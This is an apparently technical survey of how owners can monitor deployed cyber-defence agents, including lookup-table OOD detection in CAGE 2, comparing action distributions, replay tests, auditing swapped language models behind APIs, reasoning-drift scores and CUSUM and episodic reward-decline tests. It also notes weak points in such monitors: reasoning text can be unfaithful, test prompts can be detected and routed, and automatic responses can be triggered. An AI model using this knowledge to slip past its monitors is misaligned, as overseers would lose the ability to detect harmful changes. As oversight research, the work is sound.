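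The 15 episodes and the one episode at zero are false alarms, because the test used the same attackers as the record and nothing had changed. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on how many decisions the defender makes each day. A shorter record would cause more false alarms, because it would lack more of the ordinary but rare transitions.

The lookup requires an exact match on the whole network, so the monitor treats two states as different even if they differ only in the condition of one unimportant user machine. This works in CAGE 2 because the defender reaches only a small fraction of the 2⁵² possible bit strings. At four bits per machine, the 61-machine network that Mujtaba and colleagues built would need 244 bits. A lookup table for a network of that size would probably flag harmless new combinations constantly, though nobody has tested this monitor at that scale.

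### Finding out which part was new

The monitor can flag a transition even in a familiar situation, because the lookup includes the defender's own action. A policy that starts making strange choices in familiar states will also produce transitions missing from the record. Samaddar and colleagues report a single OOD flag, but the same record could be used to identify which part of the transition was missing. The following breakdown is an inference from how the monitor works.

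| What the record lacks | Possible causes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The state | A new attacker or new user activity | Two servers and five user machines compromised at once |
| The action in that state | A changed policy or blending rule, or a rare choice by an unchanged policy | Restore on a server with no sign of compromise |
| The result of that action in that state | A changed network or a new attack technique | A machine still compromised after Remove, where Remove had always cleared it |

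*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction for control tasks, between states that an agent rarely met in training and familiar states where its actions now have different effects. The swapped servers in *Beyond CAGE* are partly an example of the second, since the defender's old decoys stopped fooling the attacker.

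If most new flags come from unfamiliar actions in familiar states, the owner has reason to suspect the policy, whereas unfamiliar states point to the network or the attacker. Logging whether the state or the action was unfamiliar takes almost no extra work, because the monitor has to look this up anyway.

### When the attacker changes strategy

Samaddar and colleagues also tested the monitor on an attacker that starts as Meander and changes to B-line at a random moment. They report that the monitor flagged the change at the next step. The behaviour tree then restored the affected machine, and one step later the selector switched to the policy trained against B-line. With this automatic Restore, each of 1,000 episodes contained zero to two flagged transitions.

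They repeated the test without the Restore. The selector still switched to the right policy, but the network kept moving into states missing from the record, and the flags continued. A likely reason is that the B-line policy was trained only on attacks that were B-line from the start, so its training did not include a network half taken over by Meander. Choosing the right policy may therefore not be enough if the network is already in a state outside that policy's training data.

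In another test, the team made B-line an unknown attacker by removing the policy trained against it, the matching record and the selector. The monitor again detected the switch promptly. Many more transitions per episode were out of distribution than with a known attacker, because the system had no knowledge of the states and transitions the unknown strategy produces. A burst of flags that subsides after a step or two may therefore call for a different response from one that continues for the rest of the episode.

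Detection within one step is fast, but B-line and Meander are very different attackers. The monitor evaluates each transition separately, so an attacker that combined familiar moves in an unfamiliar order might not trigger it. The team also did not test the monitor on altered networks like those in *Beyond CAGE*. The monitor would probably flag some results of failed decoys, but that is a guess.

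Restore is also disruptive because it interrupts service on the machine. With the threshold at zero, an automatic Restore would have run in 15 of 1,000 ordinary Meander episodes, and at 0.00001 it would have run at least once in every episode. On a live network, an attacker who discovered the rule could get the defender to take an important server offline by behaving oddly near it. A less drastic response might be to alert a person and limit the defender to reversible actions until that person replies.

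The automatic response also affects the baseline. The log should distinguish Restores triggered by the monitor from those chosen by the policy. Otherwise a week of OOD flags would raise the Restore rate, and the increase would look like policy drift.

### Unfamiliar situations can be harmless

An OOD flag means that the record offers little or no evidence about a situation, but the defender may still act well in it. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can you trust your Agent?* that an unknown situation does not imply a harmful decision without further assumptions. When they compared detectors in experiments, they found it hard to separate harmless OOD events from potentially unsafe ones, and how good a detector looked depended on how they defined "unknown".

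*Beyond CAGE* found that unfamiliar conditions hurt performance only in some cases. Adding attack routes barely affected the tuned single network, whose score went from −73.4 to −74.3. The defender with separate policies for action and target did better against the unfamiliar version of Meander than against the original, losing 42.1 points instead of 57.9. A monitor that treated every unfamiliar attacker as an emergency would have taken control from that defender while it was performing better than usual.

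This problem may grow as defenders improve. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, King, Bowman and Huang (2025) replace the fixed list of machines with a graph that links machines and other parts of the system by their relationships. They report that their agents can defend new networks without retraining. If that holds up, an exact-match monitor would flag almost everything on a new network even while the defender defended it well. To avoid this, the monitor would need a description of the network as general as the defender's.

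Nor does a familiar situation guarantee a good decision, since the record includes the approved policy's habitual mistakes.

### Detectors for continuous measurements

A lookup table cannot handle measurements such as traffic volume or processor load, because almost no exact value occurs twice. The usual alternative is to predict the next state and measure the error. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) train five neural networks on normal transitions. Each network predicts a range of next states from the current state and action. Their detector, PEDM, draws 200 samples from each network, compares all 1,000 with the actual next state, and combines the errors into one score. It flags the transition if the score exceeds a threshold set on normal data held out from training. The researchers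 tested PEDM on simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole and moving a robot arm.

PEDM examines one step at a time, so it is weak against small disturbances that persist. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) tested it on noise that kept the same strength but became correlated, so that an error at one step tended to carry over to later ones. The paper measured detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal moment scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. PEDM scored about 0.5 in the simplest test. The paper's own detector, DEXTER, measures how unusual the last ten steps are, using statistics such as peaks and correlations. It scored 0.89 and 0.83 on two patterns of correlation.

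The ranking reversed on sudden, severe disturbances. For strong noise in the pole-balancing agent's actions, PEDM scored 0.98 and DEXTER 0.55. When each detector was given a rule that accumulates scores over time, PEDM raised the alarm after an average of 1.7 steps and DEXTER after 69.4. For weak noise, PEDM took 76.3 steps and DEXTER 42.1. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest that a combination might work best. For a cyber defender, a persistent fault might be a sensor that keeps missing the same sort of alert, and a sudden one might be a new exploit that takes over a machine in one step. These parallels are inferences, since all the tests used control tasks.

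More recent detectors do better on some tests, but it is still unclear which is best. Prashant and colleagues train five models to reconstruct the next state from the previous one, and flag a transition only when all five have large errors. On LunarLander, a simple spacecraft-landing simulator, their detector scored 0.81 overall, compared with 0.65 for PEDM and 0.66 for DEXTER. They say their method guarantees a chosen detection rate, but with more false alarms. That guarantee deserves some caution because they set the threshold using only normal transitions. This can limit how often normal behaviour triggers an alarm, but it can't by itself guarantee a detection rate for a disturbance that nobody has recorded.

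*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of disturbance in LunarLander. PEDM had the highest average AUROC, at 0.87, far above its score in the Prashant study, which used the same simulator. The two studies used different disturbances and scoring methods, so neither figure would transfer to a computer network.

No detector was best on every disturbance, and for some disturbances every detector failed. For each disturbance, the table gives the result for the detector with the highest AUROC.

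| Disturbance | Highest AUROC | Normal moments flagged if the threshold catches 95% of abnormal ones |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | 0.999 | 0% |
| Movement that gradually becomes exaggerated | 0.869 | 49% |
| Readings that arrive several steps late | 0.697 | 85% |
| One action whose effect has changed | 0.636 | 88% |

The two disturbances that were hardest to detect also occur in cyber defence. Security logs often arrive late, and each late reading looks normal. The effect of a single action can also change, as in the earlier example where Remove quietly stopped working against a new exploit. The results suggest that a general OOD detector may be a poor way to catch either problem, and that checking log timestamps and measuring how often each type of action succeeds would be more direct.

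A high AUROC also did not ensure a quick alarm. After a disturbance began, PEDM took an average of 272 of the remaining 334 steps to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score seen in normal validation data. A detector based on rolling-window statistics had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.84 but took only 49 steps.

Mittag and colleagues also found that some tests make a detector look better than it is. One detector scored 0.90 when they compared moments after the disturbance with moments before it in the same run. However, the scores it assigned tended to rise towards the end of a run even when nothing was wrong. When they instead compared moments after the disturbance with the same steps in normal runs, the detector scored 0.54, little better than guessing. The same problem could arise in cyber episodes, because the late stages of an attack differ from the early stages even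 when the defender and the attacker both behave as they did in training.

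## Detecting a change in how the policy chooses

In a familiar situation, the monitor can look for policy drift directly by comparing the defender's choices with approved ones. Total counts of each intervention are a poor basis for this comparison because they also depend on how often each kind of situation arises, as does a baseline that averages over attackers.

### Why total counts mislead

Suppose an approved policy chooses Restore in 1% of quiet steps and 30% of attack steps, and attacks take up 10% of all steps. The overall Restore rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. The table compares that baseline with two other months, each of 10,000 steps.

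| Month | Steps under attack | Restore rate when quiet | Restore rate under attack | Restores when quiet | Restores under attack | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | 1% | 30% | 90 | 300 | 3.9% |
| More attacks, same policy | 30% | 1% | 30% | 70 | 900 | 9.7% |
| Fewer attacks, changed policy | 3.3% | 3% | 30% | 290 | 99 | 3.9% |

A monitor that tracked only the overall rate would alert in the month with more attacks, when the policy was working as approved. It would not alert in the month with fewer attacks, even though the defender carried out 200 more Restores on a quiet network.

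The overall rate of an action a is

P(a) = Σ w(s) × π(a | s)

where the sum runs over situations s, w(s) is the share of steps spent in each situation, and π(a | s) is the policy's probability of choosing a there. Only π describes the policy, so the monitor should compare π(a | s) with its approved value separately for each situation. If the owners want a single figure, they can keep w at its baseline values, much as epidemiologists adjust death rates for age. The adjusted Restore rate is 3.9% in the month with more attacks and 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 30% = 5.7% in the month with the changed policy.

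This works only if the situations are defined narrowly enough, and the definitions may have to include history. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that a language model's response should be treated as conditional on everything before it as well as on the current prompt. A cyber defender that has already restored a server twice may reasonably choose differently the third time, even if its current observation is identical.

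The defender also influences which situations it faces. A policy that has become slow to remove malware will spend more of its time under attack, so drift can itself change the mix of situations. Adjusting for the mix removes that part of drift's effect, so the monitor should also report the change in mix.

### Two measures of difference

Total variation distance and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence each summarise the difference between two sets of action probabilities in one number. If P is the approved policy's distribution over actions in some situation and Q is the deployed policy's, then

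TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(a) × ln(Q(a) / P(a))

Here is an invented example for an exploited user machine.

| Action | Approved (P) | Deployed (Q) | Absolute difference | Q × ln(Q / P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Remove | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.224 |
| Restore | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.458 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.234 |

The total variation distance is half of 0.60, or 0.30, so 30 in every 100 decisions have moved from one action to another. The distance ranges from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies that never choose the same action.

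The KL divergence is 0.234, which is how much evidence of the change each decision provides on average if the monitor knows which change to look for. After 20 independent decisions, the total is about 4.7. Since e^4.7 is about 110, the recorded choices will typically be over 100 times as probable under the deployed policy as under the approved one. The direction matters, because the reverse divergence, KL(P ‖ Q), is 0.208.

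The two measures treat rare actions differently. If Restore rises from 20% to 23% and Remove falls by the same amount, the total variation distance is 0.03 and the KL divergence is about 0.003. If Restore instead rises from 0.1% to 3.1%, with the same fall in Remove, the distance is still 0.03 but the divergence is about 0.077, more than 25 times as large. KL divergence is therefore better at revealing a drastic action that the approved policy almost never took. It becomes infinite if the deployed policy takes an action to which the baseline gives zero probability, which is reasonable if the action is forbidden but unhelpful if it just didn't occur during recording. Adding 0.5 to each action's count in the baseline record keeps the divergence finite.

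Small samples inflate both measures, so a distance is hard to interpret without knowing how many decisions it is based on. In the example above, 20 decisions by an unchanged policy would show an average total variation distance of about 0.10 from its true probabilities. With 2,000 decisions, the average falls to about 0.01.

### Replaying saved observations

Live traffic provides matched situations slowly, and rare ones hardly at all, but replay avoids the wait. The owners save a fixed set of observations with the approved policy's outputs, and regularly feed the observations to a copy of the deployed policy. The copy is disconnected from the network, so its outputs can't affect it. Because the observations are the same each time, any change in the outputs can't be due to a change in the mix of situations.

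The saved set can differ from ordinary traffic and include many more compromised servers than the defender would meet in a year, since bad choices do the most harm in those cases. The copy has to include everything that affects the choice, such as the software that prepares observations and the rule that picks an action. If operators have changed the defender's priorities through policy shaping, the blended policy needs its own set of approved answers.

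If a frozen policy always takes its most probable action, a single different action for the same input shows that something has changed. The cause may be a replaced neural network or a fault in how the software prepares the observation. It may also be a harmless effect of a new processor or software library, which can introduce tiny numerical differences that change which of two nearly tied actions ranks first. Comparing the action probabilities helps identify these harmless cases. A drop in the probability of Remove from 50.01% to 49.99% could be rounding, but a drop from 80% to 45% is too large for rounding to explain.

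A policy that samples its actions from a probability distribution will sometimes choose different actions for the same observation, even if the policy hasn't changed. If the monitor can read those probabilities, it can calculate the distances directly. Otherwise, it has to present each observation many times. In the example above, suppose the monitor presents the observation 20 times and flags it if the policy chooses Restore nine times or more. It will flag an unchanged policy about 1% of the time and catch the rise from 0.20 to 0.50 about 75% of the time. With 500 saved observations, a 1% rate means about five false flags per replay, so the monitor has to combine the results before it alerts anyone.

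If a defender keeps learning, its owners can use replay to see how far its choices have moved and in which situations, and decide whether to approve the change. Xie, citing work on multi-agent systems, notes that a fixed baseline may be inadequate when deployed agents learn. The owners could allow large changes in the choice of decoys but require approval for any rise in the probability of restoring a server that shows no sign of compromise. They should also switch off learning in the copy used for replay, because the test itself may otherwise change its choices.

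Replaying single observations can miss changes that depend on memory. A defender that identifies the attacker from several steps of behaviour needs those steps to make a realistic choice, so the owners have to save whole histories and play each one up to the decision they want to test. For a language-model defender, they need the full contents of the context window. Replay also can't show the consequences of a new choice. If the approved policy removed malware from a machine and the deployed one would restore the machine instead, the saved history doesn't show what happens after the Restore. The owners need a simulator or a practice network to find out which choice works better.

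Replay also cannot reveal a change in how the policy chooses in situations missing from the replay set. If someone alters the policy to ignore attacks on one server, it will pass every replay unless the set includes an attack on that server. The monitor therefore still needs to compare live choices within matched situations.

### Detecting a changed language model

Many organisations rent access to a language model and cannot inspect its files. The provider may update, compress or replace the model without changing its name. Faults can also change its behaviour. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded its Claude models' answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and affected 16% of requests to one model at the peak.

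A two-sample test can detect a change in a model from its answers alone. The tester collects answers to fixed prompts from a trusted version and from the current version, then calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both sets came from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, achieved a median power (the probability of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against a range of changes, with an average of ten samples per prompt. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which companies serve a model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed in distribution from those of the weights Meta had released.

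Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five prompts that each ask the model to choose from a short list, such as numbers, letters or colours. Models have different favourites even when a prompt tells them to choose at random. The tester collects 1,000 trusted answers per prompt once, and then 50 per prompt for each audit, or 250 requests. For each prompt, the test calculates Pearson's chi-squared statistic,

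χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

where O is the number of times an answer occurred in one of the two samples and E is the number expected if both samples had the same distribution. The same formula works for defensive actions. If an approved policy chose Restore in 200 of 1,000 replays of an observation and the deployed one chose it in 25 of 50, χ² is about 25.5. With only two categories (Restore or anything else), a value above 3.84 would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

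The five prompts produce five p-values, each the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed. Miao and colleagues combine them with the Cauchy combination test:

T = (1/J) Σ tan[π(½ − p_j)]

Here J is the number of prompts, p_j is the p-value for prompt j, and π is the usual constant. The formula converts a very small p-value into a very large number, so one revealing prompt can outweigh several uninformative ones. If four p-values are 0.5 and the fifth is 0.001, the combined p-value is about 0.005, whereas a simple average would be 0.4. The method also tolerates dependent p-values, so it would be a reasonable way to combine hundreds of replayed observations.

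Chauvin and colleagues need far fewer requests because they choose the few prompts that leave two candidates for the model's first word almost exactly tied. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, as low as possible. Most prompts then produce the same first word every time, and a small change to the model has no visible effect. When two words are nearly tied, the same change can be visible. For example, if their scores are equal and the temperature is 0.01, raising one score by 0.01 raises that word's probability from 50% to 73%. If that word had already led by a whole point, the change would be invisible.

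The method selects prompts by submitting random ones three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. This worked on about three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. Each later check uses five prompts, compares three new answers to each with 50 saved ones, and averages the total variation distance across the prompts.

| Test | Requests per check | Changes it had to detect | Result |
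|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Average of 10 per prompt | A range of distortions of the same model | Median power 77.4% |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | Complete replacement by another model | Over 99.5% of decisions correct, for the four models in a cost analysis |
| Chauvin and colleagues | 15 | Small alterations to the weights of nine open models | AUROC 0.90 |

These results are not directly comparable, since replacing a whole model is a much larger change than adjusting its weights. Chauvin and colleagues found that, on the small alterations, the test by Gao and colleagues scored only 0.61 at the same cost and needed about 30 times that cost to reach 0.88.

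The 99.5% also gives little assurance about false alarms. It averages sixteen cases, and the model was replaced in all but one of them. A false alarm rate of 5%, the level the test aims for, would lower the average by only 0.3 percentage points. An owner who ran the audit daily at that rate would get about 18 false alarms a year.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. A provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirection of requests to an entirely different model. The other seven have no direct confirmation.

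An alarm from one of these tests does not prove that the model itself has changed. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and altered its configuration in 26 ways, such as adding a system prompt (instructions sent with every request). A Claude model passed at least 69% of audits after minor alterations, but a DeepSeek model passed at most 1% after moderate ones, such as an instruction to answer directly. This sensitivity is inconvenient for a customer checking a supplier's honesty, but it is partly an advantage for the owner of a cyber defender, because an unapproved system prompt can change the defender's policy as much as a new model can.

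The larger problem for a defender is that a model's favourite colour doesn't indicate when it will isolate a server. A replacement model might make the same defensive choices, and an unchanged model might make different ones after losing an instruction from its context. An owner could instead give the model saved incidents, each with its full context and the permitted actions, and apply the same statistics to its choices. This is an inference, since none of these tests involved a cyber defender.

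Realistic saved incidents would also resemble the defender's ordinary traffic, which should make them harder to recognise as tests. Miao and colleagues warn that a dishonest intermediary could recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this with queries that resemble ordinary traffic, though its method requires a local copy of the reference model.

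A model can also change while the test is running, or handle only some of the requests. *You've Changed* (2025) examines this by replacing part of one model's output with another's and comparing the distributions of text features. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, where two models each answered half the requests, 50 answers per prompt were enough to estimate each model's share with a typical error of about six percentage points. During a short incident, a defender may not make enough requests for this estimate.

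### Tracking stated reasoning

A language-model defender might keep making the same choices for different reasons. *Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) gives the example of a bank's agent that still approves 73% of credit applications but has begun to justify the approvals differently, in a way an applicant could exploit. The paper proposes monitoring both the model's outputs and the reasoning it writes before each action. A cyber equivalent would be a defender that used to isolate laptops because they had malware and now isolates them because of their users' job titles.

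One method converts each piece of written reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For the highest-risk agents, it averages at least 500 vectors from approved runs and compares the result with the average of the latest 100. The drift score is one minus the cosine similarity of the two averages, so it is zero when they point in the same direction.

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj caution that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect how it reached its answer. A stable score therefore does not guarantee that the hidden reasoning is correct or unchanged. They treat a large, lasting shift in the score as a reason for review, and want the score used alongside tests of outputs and behaviour.

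The evidence is also thin. The test used artificial vectors for 17 imaginary agents and involved no language model. All ten agents with unchanged vectors stayed below the threshold, and all seven with injected drift scored at least three times the threshold, but the injected drift was large.

The threshold is easy to set too low. In the simulation, one threshold was based on splitting 500 approved vectors into two halves and comparing their averages. The noise in that comparison is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008, but the noise in live use is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. With that threshold, the monitor flagged about 90% of unchanged agents in the highest-risk group instead of the intended 5%. Drawing repeated samples of 500 and 100 from the approved vectors solved the problem. A monitor that compares action frequencies also needs a threshold based on the sample sizes it uses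 live.

An average over all reasoning can mislead for the same reason a total count of Restores can. A month of ransomware would produce more text about ransomware, which could move the average even if the policy hasn't drifted. The comparison would probably have to be within each type of incident.

### Signals from inside the policy

Owners who can see inside a policy may detect a change before it affects performance. The most relevant evidence comes from an attacking agent that was still in training. Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Black Box*, trained it in CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator of attacks on computer networks, and recorded its temporal-difference (TD) error. This is the gap between the value the agent predicted for an action and a better estimate after seeing the result:

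TD error = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the predicted long-term value of action a in state s, r is the reward received, and s′ is the next state. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is the discount factor for future rewards, 0.95 in this study. If the agent predicted a value of 10, received no reward and reached a state where the highest predicted action value was 4, the error would be 0 + 0.95 × 4 − 10 = −6.2.

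During training, a simulated defender disabled the attacking agent's most valuable action. The average size of the TD error rose about sevenfold, while the reward fell only slightly and soon recovered because the agent found other actions that worked. Someone monitoring only the reward could easily have missed that the agent now preferred different actions. When a different simulated defender kept restoring compromised machines at random, the TD error stayed high, but the reward also fell to about 60–70% of its normal level, so monitoring the reward would have been enough to detect the problem.

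In a larger simulated network, Goel and colleagues tracked the entropy of another attacking agent's policy. Entropy is −Σ p × ln p over the action probabilities p, and is low when the policy almost always chooses the same action. The agent's entropy collapsed between training episodes 19 and 25, while its reward was still improving. The reward worsened later, and from episode 28 onward the agent favoured a single action.

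A monitor could calculate entropy for any defender that exposes its probabilities, but entropy does not depend on which action has which probability. If Remove and Restore swapped their approved probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20, the entropy would stay at 0.80 while the total variation distance rose to 0.50. Entropy is useful for noticing that a learning defender has stopped varying its choices, but it is a poor substitute for comparing those choices with the approved ones.

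Goel and colleagues expect their approach to extend to defenders, but they tested it only on attackers. TD error would be harder to use on a live network because its formula includes the reward, and the owner would first need a measurable substitute for that.

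## Detecting a lasting decline in outcomes

A defender can keep making its approved choices after those choices have stopped working. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that deployed reinforcement-learning systems should keep learning, demonstrates this with a simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusts. A policy fixed at the end of training fails as friction builds up.

A monitor therefore has to track results as well as choices, but on a live network nobody knows how many machines an attacker controls, which is the most important result. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a review of the breaches the security company investigated in 2025, reports that attackers were inside a network for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, up from 11 the year before. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in only 52% of investigations. An outside body told them in 34%, and the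 attacker did in 14%. These figures exclude undiscovered intrusions.

Even a simulator's reward can miss compromises. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, point out that simulators run the attacker's and defender's moves one after the other within each step and calculate the reward only at the end. If the attacker takes over a third machine and the defender then cleans one in the same step, the reward reflects two compromised machines. Bates and colleagues count compromised machines after each move and score the defender on the larger count, which is three in this example.

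Success is also hard to measure. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which describes a layered system of AI agents for network defence, notes that a precaution can disrupt services, but if it prevents an attack, its benefit is invisible. A record of visible results therefore understates how well a good defender performs.

### Substitutes for the true outcome

Owners can instead track measures that tend to worsen when the defence does. This comparison is inferred from what each measure counts, not from tests on live defenders.

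| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Service minutes lost | Disruption from interventions and from successful attacks | Falls when the defender stops intervening |
| Interventions reversed by staff | Mistakes that somebody noticed | Falls when staff review fewer interventions |
| Repeat infections | Clean-ups that failed | Falls when detection gets worse |
| Results of planted test attacks | How often and how quickly the defender contains an attack the owners know about | Covers only the kinds of attack the owners thought to plant |

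A defender that drifts towards doing nothing interrupts fewer services and gives staff fewer interventions to reverse. If it also analyses fewer machines, it finds fewer repeat infections. The first three measures then all improve while attackers move about freely, at least until the damage brings services down. Only the planted attacks would show the decline promptly. A defender that restores machines far too readily does well on planted attacks but causes more lost minutes and more reversals. Owners therefore need planted attacks and at least one measure of disruption.

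The number of reversals is meaningful only as a share of the interventions that staff reviewed. Three reversals among 30 reviewed interventions is the same rate as six among 60. Xie lists human corrections as a signal that a monitor for language models could track over time. The same signal would suit a cyber defender if staff review a random sample of interventions, because reviewing only those that caused complaints would make the rate depend on who complains.

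The closest published example to planted attacks is *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, in which an automated attacker called Lore repeatedly attacked a practice network. The researchers weighted attack cost and defence cost equally, then recalculated the scores with other weights. They also estimated how likely Lore was to compromise each machine if nobody interrupted it. An owner who plants attacks needs similar estimates, because an attack that would have failed anyway provides no evidence about the defender.

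Tracking the four measures separately takes more tests than combining them into one score, but it avoids having to choose weights. Hand-chosen weights could probably hide a decline in a monitor's score, and they can evidently misdirect training. In a simple simulator called Yawning Titan, Bates and colleagues rewarded some defenders only for steps in which no machine was compromised. They gave others a detailed reward, with penalties for each compromised machine and for costly actions. On average, the defenders with the detailed reward let the attacker compromise more machines.

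Outcome measures also tend to be late. If staff discover in March an intrusion that began in February, February's record was too favourable and needs correcting. Even a reward available at every step can be slow to reveal a problem. Across 168 trials with reinforcement-learning agents in *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026), monitoring the reward took a median of 184 observation windows to detect a disturbance, compared with 42 for a measure of the interaction between agent and environment. Outcomes do show whether a change did harm, however. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which concerns automated risk decisions, also distinguishes harmful shifts from harmless ones and argues that harmless shifts should not trigger costly intervention.

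### Adding up small excesses with CUSUM

A lasting decline may be too small to stand out in any one hour. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from industrial quality control that adds up small excesses until they amount to strong evidence. For a count that should not rise, the rule is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

where x_t is the count in period t and k is an allowance that the method subtracts every period. The sum S starts at zero, and the monitor alerts when it reaches a threshold. Good periods reduce the sum but never take it below zero, so a long good spell cannot offset a later decline.

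Suppose an approved defender averages 2 Restores an hour and its owners want to detect a rise to 4. Each Restore interrupts service, so the count is a rough measure of disruption. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events, the best allowance is

k = (4 − 2) / ln(4 / 2) = 2.885

With this allowance, an hour's count increases the sum only if that count is more probable at a rate of 4 than at a rate of 2.

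| Hour | Restores | Count minus 2.885 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.115 | 2.230 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.115 | 3.345 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.885 | 2.460 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.115 | 5.575 |

The sum crosses an illustrative threshold of 5 in the fifth hour. No single hour is extreme, since even the approved defender would carry out six or more Restores in about one hour in 60.

In this example, the average time to a false alarm is at least 2^h hours, where h is the threshold. That is at least 32 hours for a threshold of 5 and 1,024 hours, or about six weeks, for a threshold of 10. The higher threshold also delays genuine alerts. After a rise to 4 Restores an hour, the sum grows by an average of 1.115 an hour, so it reaches 5 in roughly four and a half hours and 10 in roughly nine.

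Owners have to decide in advance how large a change they want to detect. A rise from 2 to 2.5 Restores an hour would mean 12 extra interruptions a day, but the first CUSUM would still tend to fall by 0.385 an hour. A second CUSUM designed for this smaller rise, with an allowance of 2.241, would eventually detect it.

The assumption of independence is harder to satisfy. One long attack could produce all five counts in the table even if the defender did exactly what its owners had approved. Counting only the Restores that staff later judged unnecessary would partly address this, but these could still cluster within an attack.

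### Weighting the steps of an episode

*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) presents a test for detecting a decline in a fixed policy's rewards when those rewards depend on each other. The test needs only current rewards and the rewards from a set of trusted episodes. It could instead use any other measurement that a monitor records at each step.

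Rewards within an episode are not independent, because each step starts where the previous one ended. If an attacker controls a server at step 40, the defender will probably still be losing points for it at step 41. Greenberg and Mannor measured this effect in HalfCheetah, a simulated task in which a two-dimensional cheetah must run as fast as possible. Over 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, rewards hundreds of steps apart were still correlated. The strength of the correlation depended on the stage of the episode as well as the gap between steps, and the amount of noise also changed during the episode.

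A common way round this is to treat each episode's total as a single measurement. The monitor then has to wait for the episode to end, and the total gives noisy steps the same weight as quiet ones. Greenberg and Mannor instead treat an episode as a list of T rewards. From the trusted episodes they estimate the average reward at each step and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each step varies and how each pair of steps varies together. Their test statistic is

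s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

where X is the list of rewards, 1ᵀ is a row of ones and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The result is a weighted sum in which noisy steps count for little, and steps that nearly always move together do not each count in full. The monitor declares a decline if s falls below a threshold. Greenberg and Mannor call this the Uniform Degradation Test, or UDT.

An invented episode has two uncorrelated steps whose rewards have variances of 1 and 100. The weights are 1 and 0.01. If both rewards fall by 1, their plain sum falls by 2 and has a standard deviation of about 10, so the fall is about 0.2 standard deviations. The weighted sum falls by 1.01 and has a standard deviation of about 1, so the fall is about one standard deviation. The plain sum would need about 25 times as many episodes to provide equally strong evidence.

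Greenberg and Mannor prove that if the rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution and the decline is the same at every step, no other test with the same chance of a false alarm detects the decline more often than UDT. They also prove that even if the rewards are not normally distributed, UDT is at least as powerful as the plain mean when it covers many episodes.

Real faults may affect only part of an episode. Greenberg and Mannor's Partial Degradation Test (PDT) is designed for these faults and assumes that a chosen share of the steps has declined, without specifying which ones. An exact test would have to try every possible combination, of which there are 91,390 if 90% of 40 groups of steps have declined. PDT instead subtracts the normal average from each reward, multiplies the resulting list by Σ⁻¹, and adds up the lowest 36 of the 40 values. For small declines, this is nearly as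 powerful as the exact test.

### Results on three control tasks

The experiments used simulated control tasks, not computer networks. For each task, Greenberg and Mannor trained an agent, recorded its normal rewards, and then changed the task without retraining the agent. They ran each altered version 100 times.

| Task | Goal | Steps per episode | Trusted episodes | Episodes per run | What they changed |
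|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Keep a pole pointing upwards | 200 | 3,000 | 30 | Control cost, noise in the actions, pole length, mass |
| HalfCheetah | Run as fast as possible | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 | Control cost, mass, gravity |
| Humanoid | Walk without falling | 200 | 5,000 | 30 | Control cost, leg size |

The new tests detected every increase in control cost (a penalty for using force) on all three tasks, and the added noise in Pendulum, usually within a few episodes. The plain mean, CUSUM and Hotelling's test, which checks for a change in any direction in the average rewards, were very poor at detecting these changes. In Pendulum, the plain mean missed the decline even when the control cost tripled.

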